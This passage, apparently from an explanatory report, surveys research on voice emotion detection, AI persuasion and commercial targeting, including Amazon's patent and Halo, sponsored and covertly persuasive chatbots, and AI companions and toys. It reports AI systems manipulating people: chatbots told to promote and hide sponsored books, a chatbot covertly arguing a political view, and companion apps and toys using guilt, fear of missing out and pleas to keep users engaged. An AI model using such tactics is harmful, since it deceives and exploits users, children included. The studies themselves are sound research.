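However, errors for one speaker are rarely independent. Someone with a naturally low, flat voice will still have it the next day. A cold can last a week, an accent lasts much longer, and the speaker may always stand next to a noisy fridge. If the detector has mistaken any of these for distress once, it will probably do so again. Mitra and colleagues found that accuracy varies widely between speakers, which also suggests that errors cluster in certain people.

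Suppose, then, that a person whom the detector has wrongly flagged once has a 50% chance of a second false alarm, instead of 15%.

| Rule | Distressed people flagged | Others flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alert | 225 | 1,455 | 13% |
| Two alerts, independent errors | 169 | 218 | 44% |
| Two alerts, half of the false alarms repeat | 169 | 728 | 19% |

Comparing each person's voice with how they usually sound should make detection more accurate, but the company would have to keep a record of each person's usual voice, which could mean more surveillance.

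How accurate the software needs to be depends on its use. A service that told people they were distressed after one alert would be wrong 87% of the time. A seller of sleep aids might still be satisfied, since the people it reached would be more than four times as likely to be distressed as people in general. The errors would mostly affect the 1,455 people who wrongly received messages meant for someone in distress, rather than the seller.

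The hypothetical detector is also fairly accurate. By comparison, human listeners in Luo and colleagues' study, who were judging mild frustration, caught 56% of the frustrated clips and wrongly flagged 25% of the neutral ones.

### Amazon's patent

An Amazon patent describes using voice analysis to sell products, such as cough drops to a customer who has a cold. Ars Technica's *Amazon patents Alexa tech to tell if you’re sick, depressed* reports that the company applied for the patent, US 10,096,319, in March 2017 and received it in 2018. According to *Amazon Files for Patent to Detect User Illness and Emotional State*, when a hungry customer coughs, Alexa first suggests a recipe for chicken soup, and offers to order cough drops only if the customer declines the recipe.

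RPX's *Voice-based determination of physical and emotional characteristics of users* reproduces the patent's claims, which define what the invention covers. In the most detailed claim, a smart speaker receives a spoken request and detects from the background noise that several people are present. It then infers from the voice that the person making the request has a sore throat and is excited. The device sends the recording to a server with a tag for each of these findings, and the server selects audio whose targeting criteria include a sore throat, excitement and a group of listeners.

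A broader claim in Amazon's patent requires only one tag describing the person's current state. The system scores two pieces of audio against targeting criteria and plays the one that scores higher. Klemchuk's *Amazon Files New Patent to Detect Emotions*, a law firm's summary, quotes the patent's aim of "highly targeted audio content, such as audio advertisements or prompts". Biometric Update's *Emotion and accent voice recognition capabilities patented by Amazon concern privacy experts* adds that the patent also covers identifying a person's ethnicity, accent, gender and age.

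None of this shows that Amazon has used the idea. Companies sometimes patent things only to stop competitors from building them.

### A wristband that rated its wearer's voice

Amazon did sell a product that analysed tone of voice, but for a different purpose. In August 2020 it announced Halo, a fitness wristband with a microphone. According to Quartz, customers who opted in to its Tone feature could let it sample short pieces of their speech throughout the day, or run it for up to 30 minutes to get a report on one conversation. Tone rated their voice for "positivity" and "energy", which are close to valence and arousal.

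Amazon said that Tone helped customers understand "how they may sound to others". This claims less than knowing how they felt, and it fits what human raters' labels measure. Wareable's *It can check 'energy and positivity in a customer’s voice'* (2020) quotes an Amazon example that goes a little further, attributing a customer's less positive talk with family to stress from a difficult work call. According to Wareable, Amazon also said that it processed the speech locally, did not store it, and kept the microphones off unless the customer turned on the feature.

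The privacy group EPIC objected to the collection of biometric data and to "opaque, unproven algorithms" in *Amazon Claims ‘Halo’ Device Will Monitor User’s Voice for ‘Emotional Well-Being’* (2020). The next year's model, Halo View, had no microphone, but Mozilla's *Amazon Halo View* (2022) notes that customers could still use Tone on their phones. Amazon ended support for Halo on 31 July 2023. The devices and the app stopped working the next day, and Amazon said it would delete the remaining health data. Amazon did not say in its announcement whether Tone had worked well or why it had ended the product line.

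### What companies sell now

Emotion-aware voice software is still on sale. Hume AI offers a voice interface that analyses the tune, rhythm and timbre of speech along with the words, then adapts what it says and how it says it. Contrary Research, which is part of an investment firm, reports that Hume released the third version in May 2025 and that a newer model supported more languages by January 2026. The profile describes how the product works and how fast it replies, but reply speed doesn't show whether the software has judged the speaker's mood correctly.

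A device maker can build Hume's interface into its products instead of developing speech emotion recognition itself. Using such software to choose advertisements on home speakers remains unproven.

Software can also estimate emotion from text alone. Bee presumably does this when it identifies trends in how its owner is feeling, because it keeps only the text.

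## Does personal information make conversational AI more persuasive?

Knowing that a customer sleeps badly or sounds tired helps a seller only if it changes what the customer does. An AI system could be very persuasive without knowing anything about the person it is talking to, and even a great deal of personal data might add little. Researchers measure how persuasive AI is by comparing a persuasive chatbot with an ordinary conversation. To find out what personal data adds, they have to compare the same chatbot with and without the data. A large effect in the first comparison is not evidence that personal data makes the chatbot more persuasive.

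### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the hardest test so far of AI against human persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with an AI model or a person who tried to change their mind. These chats typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

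The AI models moved opinion by about 13 points more than the control chat did, and no group of people matched them. The brackets in the table show 95% confidence intervals, roughly the range of true values that fit the data.

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
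| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, and the researchers paid them to prepare. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see the response it would have generated at any point in their earlier conversations.

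In the fourth experiment, each of 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control chat, they increased the average donation by about 7 pence (1.5 to 11.6), while the AI increased it by about 21 pence (16.6 to 26.0). People were giving away small sums they had just received, so the result may not apply to large purchases made with their own money.

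The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants were poor at spotting false claims.

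A smart speaker may lose much of the advantage that a chatbot has on a screen. At about 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes two minutes to read aloud, and few people would listen for that long. The experiments used only text, though, so nobody knows whether a pleasant voice would make up for the loss.

Most of the effect on opinions also faded. When 2,782 participants rated the proposals again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading is reassuring for politics but less so for shopping, where a seller only needs customers to stay persuaded until they pay.

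Earlier research found no such lead for AI. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies comparing AI-written and human-written messages and found a difference in persuasiveness of 0.02 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.09), which is effectively zero. The studies varied widely. Newer models and live conversation may both help explain why later results differ.

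### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Participants in most persuasion experiments have agreed to hear an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how people are affected by a chatbot designed to persuade them during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

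For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (0.00 to 0.07), while a single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41), about ten times as much. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month rose by 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) with the covert chatbot and by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9) with the open conversation.

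The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. This only partly explains the small effect, because even among people who did receive the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat.

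The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation, because Velez and colleagues measured its effect straight afterwards, while many of the covert mentions were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who'd had an opening for the argument within a day of that survey, the effect of the covert mentions was larger, at 0.099, but still less than a third of the open conversation's.

People who used the covert chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

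The researchers asked participants who already used another AI system to bring a summary of the information it had about them, so the chatbot could often draw on an existing profile. Even with these profiles, covert persuasion was not powerful. But the researchers did not randomly withhold the profiles from anyone, so the experiment can't show whether the profiles helped a little or not at all.

A shopping assistant is in a much better position than this chatbot, which had to steer a conversation about holiday plans towards basic income. A customer who asks for a pillow has already brought up the product the assistant is there to sell.

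### Chatbots with something to sell

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top. Others talked to a chatbot running one of five leading AI models.

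| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

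The last column is an average accuracy score, in which anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made no significant difference by itself, but telling the chatbot to sell made a very large one. The drop of about six points with labels was not statistically significant. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports a similar weakness in warnings about political messages matched to personality.

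The participants did not seem to regret their choices much. People the chatbot had steered were about as likely as everyone else to keep their book when offered $1 instead. After the researchers explained the trick, the share keeping it fell by about five percentage points. But the book was free and most readers have broad tastes, so they lost little by switching from one novel to another. People might resist steering more when choosing something like a mattress.

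The chatbots promoted the sponsored books partly by adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot used either tactic. Personalising the pitch was also associated with choosing a sponsored book, but less strongly. However, the models chose their own tactics, so participants who were already interested may have given the chatbot more information to use in its pitch. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar associations in political conversations, with the same limitation.

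The study is strong evidence that a sponsored chatbot can redirect choices, but it is weak evidence about personal data because the researchers assigned the sponsorships at random, without matching any book to a reader's tastes. They suggest that a real advertiser who matched books to readers might achieve more.

Evidence from commercial products is thinner. *Persuasive or Neutral?* (2025) describes an experiment with 282 users of a US start-up's travel-planning chatbot. Users bought more subscriptions when the chatbot's instructions specified an enthusiastic tone than when they specified no tone, but instructions to sound expressionless also increased sales. With so few users, the result is hard to interpret.

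Sponsored answers have also reached general assistants. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) cites a February 2026 OpenAI post titled "Testing ads in ChatGPT". In Microsoft Copilot, a new system for choosing ads raised revenue per thousand by 22% in a 20-day test, according to *AdsWorldEngine* (2026). The system also increased the share of eligible places that carried ads by 74%, so the extra revenue may have come from showing more ads rather than more persuasive ones.

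*Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a survey of only 48 people, in which 65% called advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and 4% called them acceptable.

### The case for matching messages to people

The idea that personal data makes persuasion stronger is older than chatbots. In 2017, Matz and colleagues published a Facebook experiment involving more than 3.5 million people. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* reports that Matz and colleagues predicted users' personalities, focusing on extraversion and openness to experience, and showed them matching advertisements. These advertisements appeared to be more persuasive, and the researchers recorded differences in what people bought.

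Experiments on advertising platforms have a weakness that a large sample doesn't fix. When an advertiser tests a lively advertisement against a quiet one, the platform's software learns who responds to each and shows the lively one to people likely to click on it, so the two audiences are not random halves. If the lively version does better, the cause could be the wording or the people who saw it.

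Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, call this "divergent delivery" and demonstrate it on a major advertising platform. *On the Persistent Mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B Tests* (2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used such tools and found that most were wrongly presented as randomised experiments. The 2017 result could still be true, but this is a reason not to treat it as settled, despite its sample of 3.5 million people.

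*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies run outside the platforms, with 1,788 people in total. OpenAI's models wrote messages for particular personalities or values. In the first study, 120 people compared pairs of iPhone advertisements, such as one written for an outgoing person and one for a reserved person. More extraverted people tended to prefer the outgoing version. Matching also worked for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness.

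Preferring one iPhone advertisement to another is very different from buying an iPhone, although some of the later studies asked about willingness to pay. The participants had also filled in a personality questionnaire, whereas a company listening at home would have to infer their personalities. Interests are much simpler to guess, yet the interest labels in the Alexa and Google experiments could be badly wrong.

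### The same chatbot with and without the data

The best-known evidence for personalised AI persuasion comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In their study, 900 people debated either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

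Participants had 81% higher odds (26% to 161%) of ending up agreeing more with their opponent when that opponent was GPT-4 with those facts than when it was a human without them. When neither had the facts, the odds were 22% higher with GPT-4 (−16% to 77%), which is too uncertain to show an advantage. Having the facts did not detectably help human debaters.

The study does not establish that the six facts made GPT-4 more persuasive. To show that, GPT-4 with the facts has to beat GPT-4 without them. The original article reported that it did, with a P value of 0.04, just under the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance. In September 2026 the researchers published an *Author Correction* because they had made a calculation error. The correct P value is 0.07. The facts are associated with a 49% increase in the odds, but the interval runs from −3% to 128%, so they may have helped a lot or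 not at all.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, gives a more precise answer. In it, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers tested three ways of using personal data. The first gave the model the participant's opinion and their reasons for holding it. The second used this information and nine demographic and political details, such as age and party, to train the model, and the third used the same data to select the model's replies.

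Taken together, the three methods made the models 0.43 percentage points more persuasive (0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point in any of the experiments. The average conversation in the study moved opinion by 9.4 points, so personal data added about a twentieth of that amount. Telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with a basic instruction to be persuasive.

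These two studies disagree less than people often suppose, because one measured a small benefit precisely and the other, once corrected, is compatible with anything from no benefit to a big one. An earlier experiment, *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), is broadly consistent with the larger study. It found that political messages GPT-4 had tailored to the reader were no more persuasive overall than its generic ones.

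Personal data might have more effect over repeated conversations. In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships every day for five days. One group's chatbot had memory of earlier conversations, another's had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third's had neither.

People noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. After the first day, both personalised groups reported following the chatbot's advice less than the unpersonalised group did, by about 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. This gap later narrowed. The memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day, so its instructions to personalise are more likely than personal data to have caused the initial gap.

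The clearest hint of an effect, which Akbulut and colleagues treat as exploratory, was that the rate at which people revealed personal details rose faster with the chatbot that remembered them. If this holds up, memory may help a company collect information before it helps the company persuade anyone. But the study is only indirect evidence about persuasion, because the chatbot wasn't trying to sell anything or win an argument.

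### Why the results may differ

Researchers disagree about which personal facts matter. Teeny and Matz objected to the 2024 GPT-4 experiment because it used ten demographic facts instead of rich psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that facts such as age and party shape political views and are what campaigns actually have. They agreed that richer data might work better. A home assistant could hold richer data than either side tested, such as a year of requests about meals, money and sleep.

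The length of the replies may matter too. A chatbot that makes 37 claims in one conversation will probably include one that suits the listener, even if it knows nothing about them. GPT-4 had to keep to one or two sentences at each stage of its debates, so choosing the right argument in advance could have mattered more. If so, personal data would help a smart speaker, which has to be brief, more than it would help a chatbot on a screen, though nobody seems to have tested this.

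Even a "non-personalised" chatbot receives personal information during a conversation. Someone who spends ten minutes explaining why they oppose a policy reveals a good deal about themselves. These experiments therefore measure the effect of giving the chatbot personal information beforehand, which may be small even if adapting to a person during the conversation matters a lot.

In a political experiment, the position is fixed, so personal data can be used only to tailor the argument. A shop can also use it to choose the product, offering a firm mattress to one customer and a cheap one to another. This could increase sales considerably without making the sales pitch any more persuasive, and the customer may be better off. An experiment that counts only purchases can't show whether personal data improved the recommendation or the argument.

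Personal data can also make a message less persuasive when the data is wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared charity appeals that AI had matched to the reader, appeals matched to the wrong sort of person, and generic ones. Correctly matched appeals raised more than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Wrongly matched appeals consistently did worse than both. If a shared speaker mistakes a woman for her husband, a pitch tailored to him could therefore persuade her less than a generic advertisement would.

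Even a very small benefit could be worthwhile for a large seller. Suppose a generic pitch sells a pillow to 5% of the people who ask about sleep, and personal data raises this to 5.25%. The seller would sell 2,500 more pillows per million conversations. An experiment would need about 120,000 people in each group to detect that difference reliably. Few university researchers could afford that, but a company with hundreds of millions of customers could do it routinely and would not have to publish the result.

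None of these experiments used speech recorded in people's homes. The personal data came from questionnaires, social media, earlier chats or what participants typed. Researchers could test household speech by recruiting volunteers who already keep a record of their conversations and offering all of them the same pillow. One group would hear a generic pitch, another a pitch based on their own household's conversations, and a third a pitch based on a stranger's. Because the product stays the same, any difference in sales would come from the pitch.

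## What does detecting emotion add to persuasion?

A shop can record that a woman sleeps badly and keep that fact for months, but how miserable she feels about it changes by the hour. A seller who could detect the feeling might use it to time an offer, waiting to suggest a pillow until she sounds worn out. The seller might also choose the appeal to suit her mood, promising comfort if she sounds sad and a bargain if she sounds cheerful. An assistant might adjust its tone during a conversation, backing off when she sounds annoyed and pressing on when she sounds interested.

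All of this requires software that can recognise the feeling, and people who respond differently from everyone else when they feel that way. Sellers have much less evidence of that difference than one might expect.

### How much a detector can add

Suppose a message works on b of every 100 people in an ordinary state, and on b + d of every 100 people in the state the seller is looking for, such as distress. If a share q of the population is distressed, a message sent to people at random works at an average rate of b + qd. Now suppose the seller sends it only to people whom a detector has flagged. If a share p of them really are distressed (the detector's precision), the average rate is b + pd. The detector therefore adds:

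(b + pd) − (b + qd) = (p − q)d

The values of p and q in the table come from the invented distress detector described earlier and assume that its errors are independent. The values of b and d are also invented. Both are 2, so distress doubles the response.

| Who gets the message | People | Share distressed | Sales per 100 messages | Total sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 3% | 2.06 | 206 |
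| People flagged once | 1,680 | 13% | 2.27 | 38 |
| People flagged twice | 387 | 44% | 2.9 | 11 |
| Distressed people only (a perfect detector) | 300 | 100% | 4 | 12 |

Even with such a large effect of distress, selecting people after one alert raises the sales rate by only about 10%. Requiring two alerts raises it by about 40%, but the audience shrinks much faster than the rate grows. A company that can send messages for almost nothing would do better to send them to everyone.

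An emotion detector is more useful to a seller who can make only a few offers. People would soon stop using a kitchen speaker that made offers all day. If it can make only one offer a week, the seller has a reason to choose the evening when the person is most likely to buy.

If d is zero, even a perfect detector adds nothing. If d is negative, because distressed people are less likely to buy, targeting them loses sales, and the seller would sell more by using the detector to avoid them. The model counts only sales, so a purchase the buyer later regrets counts as much as any other.

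### Choosing the moment

The best-known case of a company linking moods to advertising involved social media activity rather than voice recordings. On 1 May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked 23-page Facebook document. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*, the document described how algorithms could use posts and contacts to work out when young people, some as young as 14, felt "anxious", "useless" or "a failure", and how advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost". Consumerist's *Facebook Reportedly Let Advertisers Target Teens Who Feel “Worthless”* (2017) puts the number of high-school pupils, students and young adults covered at 6.4 million, in Australia and New Zealand.

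Facebook called the article misleading in its reply, *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, and wrote that it "does not offer tools to target people based on their emotional state". It said that an Australian researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data was anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used it to target advertisements. Facebook admitted that the research had not gone through its usual review and, according to Mumbrella's *Facebook rejects claims it targets ‘insecure’ teens*, accepted that the document was real.

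Some headlines, including *Facebook research targeted insecure youth, leaked documents show* (Pells, 2017), went further than the evidence. A description of how advertisers could reach unhappy teenagers does not show that any advertiser did. But Facebook's denial is also incomplete. The marketing publication WARC quotes a passage on weekly patterns, in which Monday to Thursday is "about building confidence" and the weekend is for "broadcasting achievements". An advertiser could use this pattern to run a campaign on Tuesdays, when more of the audience feels insecure, without a tool that targets anyone by emotion. In the model, this raises q and requires no detector.

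Business Psychology, a website that summarises research for companies, describes an experiment on whether mood affects how receptive people are. A Professor Walther controlled people's moods and measured the attitudes they formed towards brands. Sad people were the most likely to form new attitudes and happy people the least. Walther suggests that sad people feel something is wrong and look for information that might help, while happy people aren't looking for anything.

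Other research suggests the opposite. Puccinelli, Wilcox and Grewal's *Consumers' Response to Commercials* cites earlier studies in which people liked and remembered commercials better after a television programme that put them in a good mood than after one that put them in a bad mood. Both findings can be right, since liking a commercial is different from forming a view of a brand, but a seller can't assume that people in a bad mood are easier to sell to.

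Companies sell mood targeting anyway. SiriusXM Media's *Are Good Moods the Key to Increasing Ad Receptivity?* claims that mood has a large effect on how receptive listeners are to advertising, and promotes a Dove campaign that used mood targeting. SiriusXM sells audio advertising, so this is better evidence that advertisers can buy mood targeting than that it works. A music service also has little need to analyse anyone's voice, because choosing a playlist of break-up songs is already a strong hint about the listener's mood.

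### Choosing the appeal

There is better evidence that mood affects which advertisement works. In one experiment, Puccinelli and colleagues showed 142 people either a film scene of a boy crying over a death or a clip from a documentary about Einstein. Each person then saw one of two 30-second commercials for the insurer Geico and could stop watching at any time. One featured an excitable film announcer, and the other, calmer one featured a retired American football player.

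Sad viewers watched the energetic commercial for 24.5 seconds on average, compared with 27.8 for viewers in a neutral mood. The difference for the calmer commercial was not significant (28.8 and 27.2 seconds). A repeat with 108 people and two grim advertisements about methamphetamine produced the same pattern, so sad viewers watched for less time because the commercial was energetic, not because it was cheerful. For sad viewers, d was negative for the energetic commercial and close to zero for the calmer one, at least when measured in seconds of attention.

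These differences are small, and the first only just reached statistical significance. They also suggest that an advertiser may not need to detect emotion. Viewers in a neutral mood watched both commercials for about the same time, so the calmer one suited everybody. The researchers recommend moderate energy when an advertiser doesn't know how viewers feel. A streaming service that has just shown a sad film can also make a fair guess about its viewers' mood without listening to them.

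Other experiments suggest that the most effective appeal depends on more than whether someone feels good or bad. Puccinelli and colleagues cite research in which people feeling an agitated emotion, such as anger, preferred products advertised as active, while people feeling a low-energy emotion preferred products advertised as relaxing. In another study they cite, viewers of sad television responded better to sad commercials than to happy ones. In *When Arousal Influences Ad Evaluation and Valence Does Not (and Vice Versa)*, Gorn, Pham and Sin used music to put people in a pleasant or unpleasant mood and found that the mood's effect on their opinion of an advertisement depended on the advertisement's emotional tone.

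In all these experiments the researchers created the mood themselves, so they hardly had to guess it. A seller relying on a detector would often guess wrong, and sending the wrong appeal can lose sales. Suppose a special message gains d sales per 100 distressed people but loses e sales per 100 of everyone else. If the detector's precision is p, meaning that a fraction p of the people it flags are actually distressed, the seller's net gain per 100 people flagged is pd − (1 − p)e sales. With d at 2 and a precision of 13%, the special message is worth using only if e is below about 0.3. With a precision of 44%, e can be as high as about 1.5. The charity appeals described earlier did worse than generic ones when they reached the wrong sort of person, which suggests that e can be well above zero.

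### Adjusting tone in mid-conversation

A salesperson watches a customer's face and adjusts the pitch, and researchers have built text-based systems that try to do something similar. In *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (2026), a persuasive agent infers from the conversation so far what the listener intends, wants and believes, then uses those inferences to choose its next strategy. A turn counts as a success if the listener's desire moves towards the persuader's goal.

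*Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* (2025) applies the idea to conversations in which one person asks another to donate to charity. When the listener reacts badly to donating, the system can switch from the "foot-in-the-door" tactic, which starts with a small request, to a logical argument. In one example, the model predicts that this switch would have raised a donation from 5 cents to $1.

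Nozue, Nakano and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, gave their agent a wider range of strategies, drawn from social psychology, behavioural economics and communication theory. It did particularly well with people who initially had little intention of doing what it asked. The same result with real customers would be valuable to a seller, because customers who already want a product would buy it anyway.

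*Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), a user study, comes closer to a system that measures feelings as it talks. The researchers instructed a chatbot to evoke a chosen emotion in the user without naming it, and to continue until it inferred that the user had felt the emotion or until five exchanges had passed. The study stopped at evoking the emotion, but a company could have the chatbot try to sell something next.

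Home speakers are weak at detecting emotion in speech, and today's voice assistants mostly miss mild frustration. Unlike a single advertisement, a conversation gives a system chances to recover from a bad guess, but most of the useful feedback is in the customer's words. "That's too expensive" is more informative than a sigh. No published experiment seems to compare the same sales assistant with and without access to the customer's tone of voice, so the size of any benefit is unknown.

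### Apps that won't take goodbye for an answer

Emotional tactics can work on people whose emotions nobody has measured. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studies apps that offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, particularly how the chatbots reply when a user says goodbye.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to software. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest conversations. They identified farewells using a list of 60 expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl". A company that wants to act at this moment can therefore detect it very accurately with a short word list.

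Next, the researchers audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a farewell and recorded the reply, 200 times per app. Two people then judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

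The study's main figure, 37%, is the average for the first five apps and excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other tactics included guilt ("I exist solely for you"), fear of missing out, and role-played force, such as grabbing the user's arm.

The audit doesn't show why the apps replied as they did. Several of them let users chat with a huge range of characters, many created by other users, so a clingy reply may come from the character's script or from the model's training. De Freitas and colleagues point out that the apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or purchases, and so benefit when people stay. That gives the companies a motive, but it doesn't prove that anyone designed the replies to keep people chatting. Whatever the cause, a company that sees clingy replies in its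 own product can choose to stop them.

To test the tactics, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative lines, chosen at random. After the polite farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. The most effective line, "before you go, I want to say one more thing," hinted at something they would miss. People who got it stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The other four lines also kept people longer than the polite farewell did. The guilt line, for example, kept them for 42 seconds.

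The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement, but that multiple is large because almost nobody stayed after a polite goodbye. The most effective line kept people for less than an extra minute and a half, and they stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. Some of the harsher lines drew replies by making people angry. Guilt explained none of the effect. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many people were replying just to be polite.

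In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the missing-out line worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it didn't depend on a long relationship with the user. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, on a 100-point scale. The average was 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the guilt line and 74 after the role-played force. After the missing-out line it was 43, about the same as after the neutral one. The tactic that kept people longest therefore didn't make them more likely to say they would leave, so customer annoyance can't be relied on to make companies drop it.

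These experiments used text and measured time spent, not purchases. They don't show that Alexa or Google's assistant does anything similar, and people seldom say goodbye to a kitchen speaker. But they do show that a fixed sentence at a well-chosen moment can influence people without any analysis of their voice. A seller would have to show that emotion detection adds to this effect.

### Toys that listen and make friends

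An AI toy combines a microphone, a chatbot and a character that a child may come to love. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four such toys for *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, and found that they listened in three ways. One toy listened only while someone held down a button. Another waited for a wake word, then kept recording for 10 seconds after the person stopped speaking. A third listened all the time and surprised the researchers by joining a nearby conversation.

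Miko 3, a small robot with a screen, sometimes behaved like the companion apps. When a researcher asked how it would feel if they left, it said it "would feel very sad". When another asked to go, it displayed a scared face and suggested a new activity. It responded to "I want to play with my friends" by starting a nursery-rhyme video. Murray and colleagues found this reply the most disconcerting, but the robot may have misheard, since it also tended to mishear its own name as the title of a shooting game.

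The link to selling is easier to see. After each exchange, Miko 3 displayed four suggestions, and the last was sometimes for content that required a subscription, at $14.99 a month or $99 a year. These suggestions appeared whether or not the family subscribed. A child who keeps tapping on a locked Disney story can then press their parents to subscribe.

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) tested Miko 3 and two soft toys, Grem and Bondu. When a tester ignored Bondu, it sent several messages to win back their attention, and when asked about overuse, it insisted that it was "real as your friend". Some toys presented themselves as always available but limited free use to 30 hours a month. In the group's poll, 22% of parents wanted an AI toy to be a companion, and 56% specifically did not.

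The group judged 27% of the toys' replies in its tests unsuitable for children. Only 4% of parents whose children use AI toys reported such a reply. The parents' figure may be too low, since they don't hear everything and a third were unsure, but the test figure may overstate what children usually hear, because testers also ask about things that few six-year-olds would raise.

According to Common Sense Media, the data that AI toys collect include recordings, analysis of emotional tone, and records of what makes a child lose interest. The children's advocacy group Fairplay argues in its *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) that companies could use such data to personalise sales pitches, and gives the example of a subscription that the toymaker Curio was planning. This worry about incentives is reasonable, but neither group reports a toy that used a child's tone of voice to time or word an offer, and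 no experiment has measured whether a toy's sad face makes a child play longer or a parent pay.

Young children may still be easier to influence than the adults who talked to Jessie. In NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, Dana Suskind, a surgeon who studies early brain development, says young children lack the conceptual tools to understand an AI companion.

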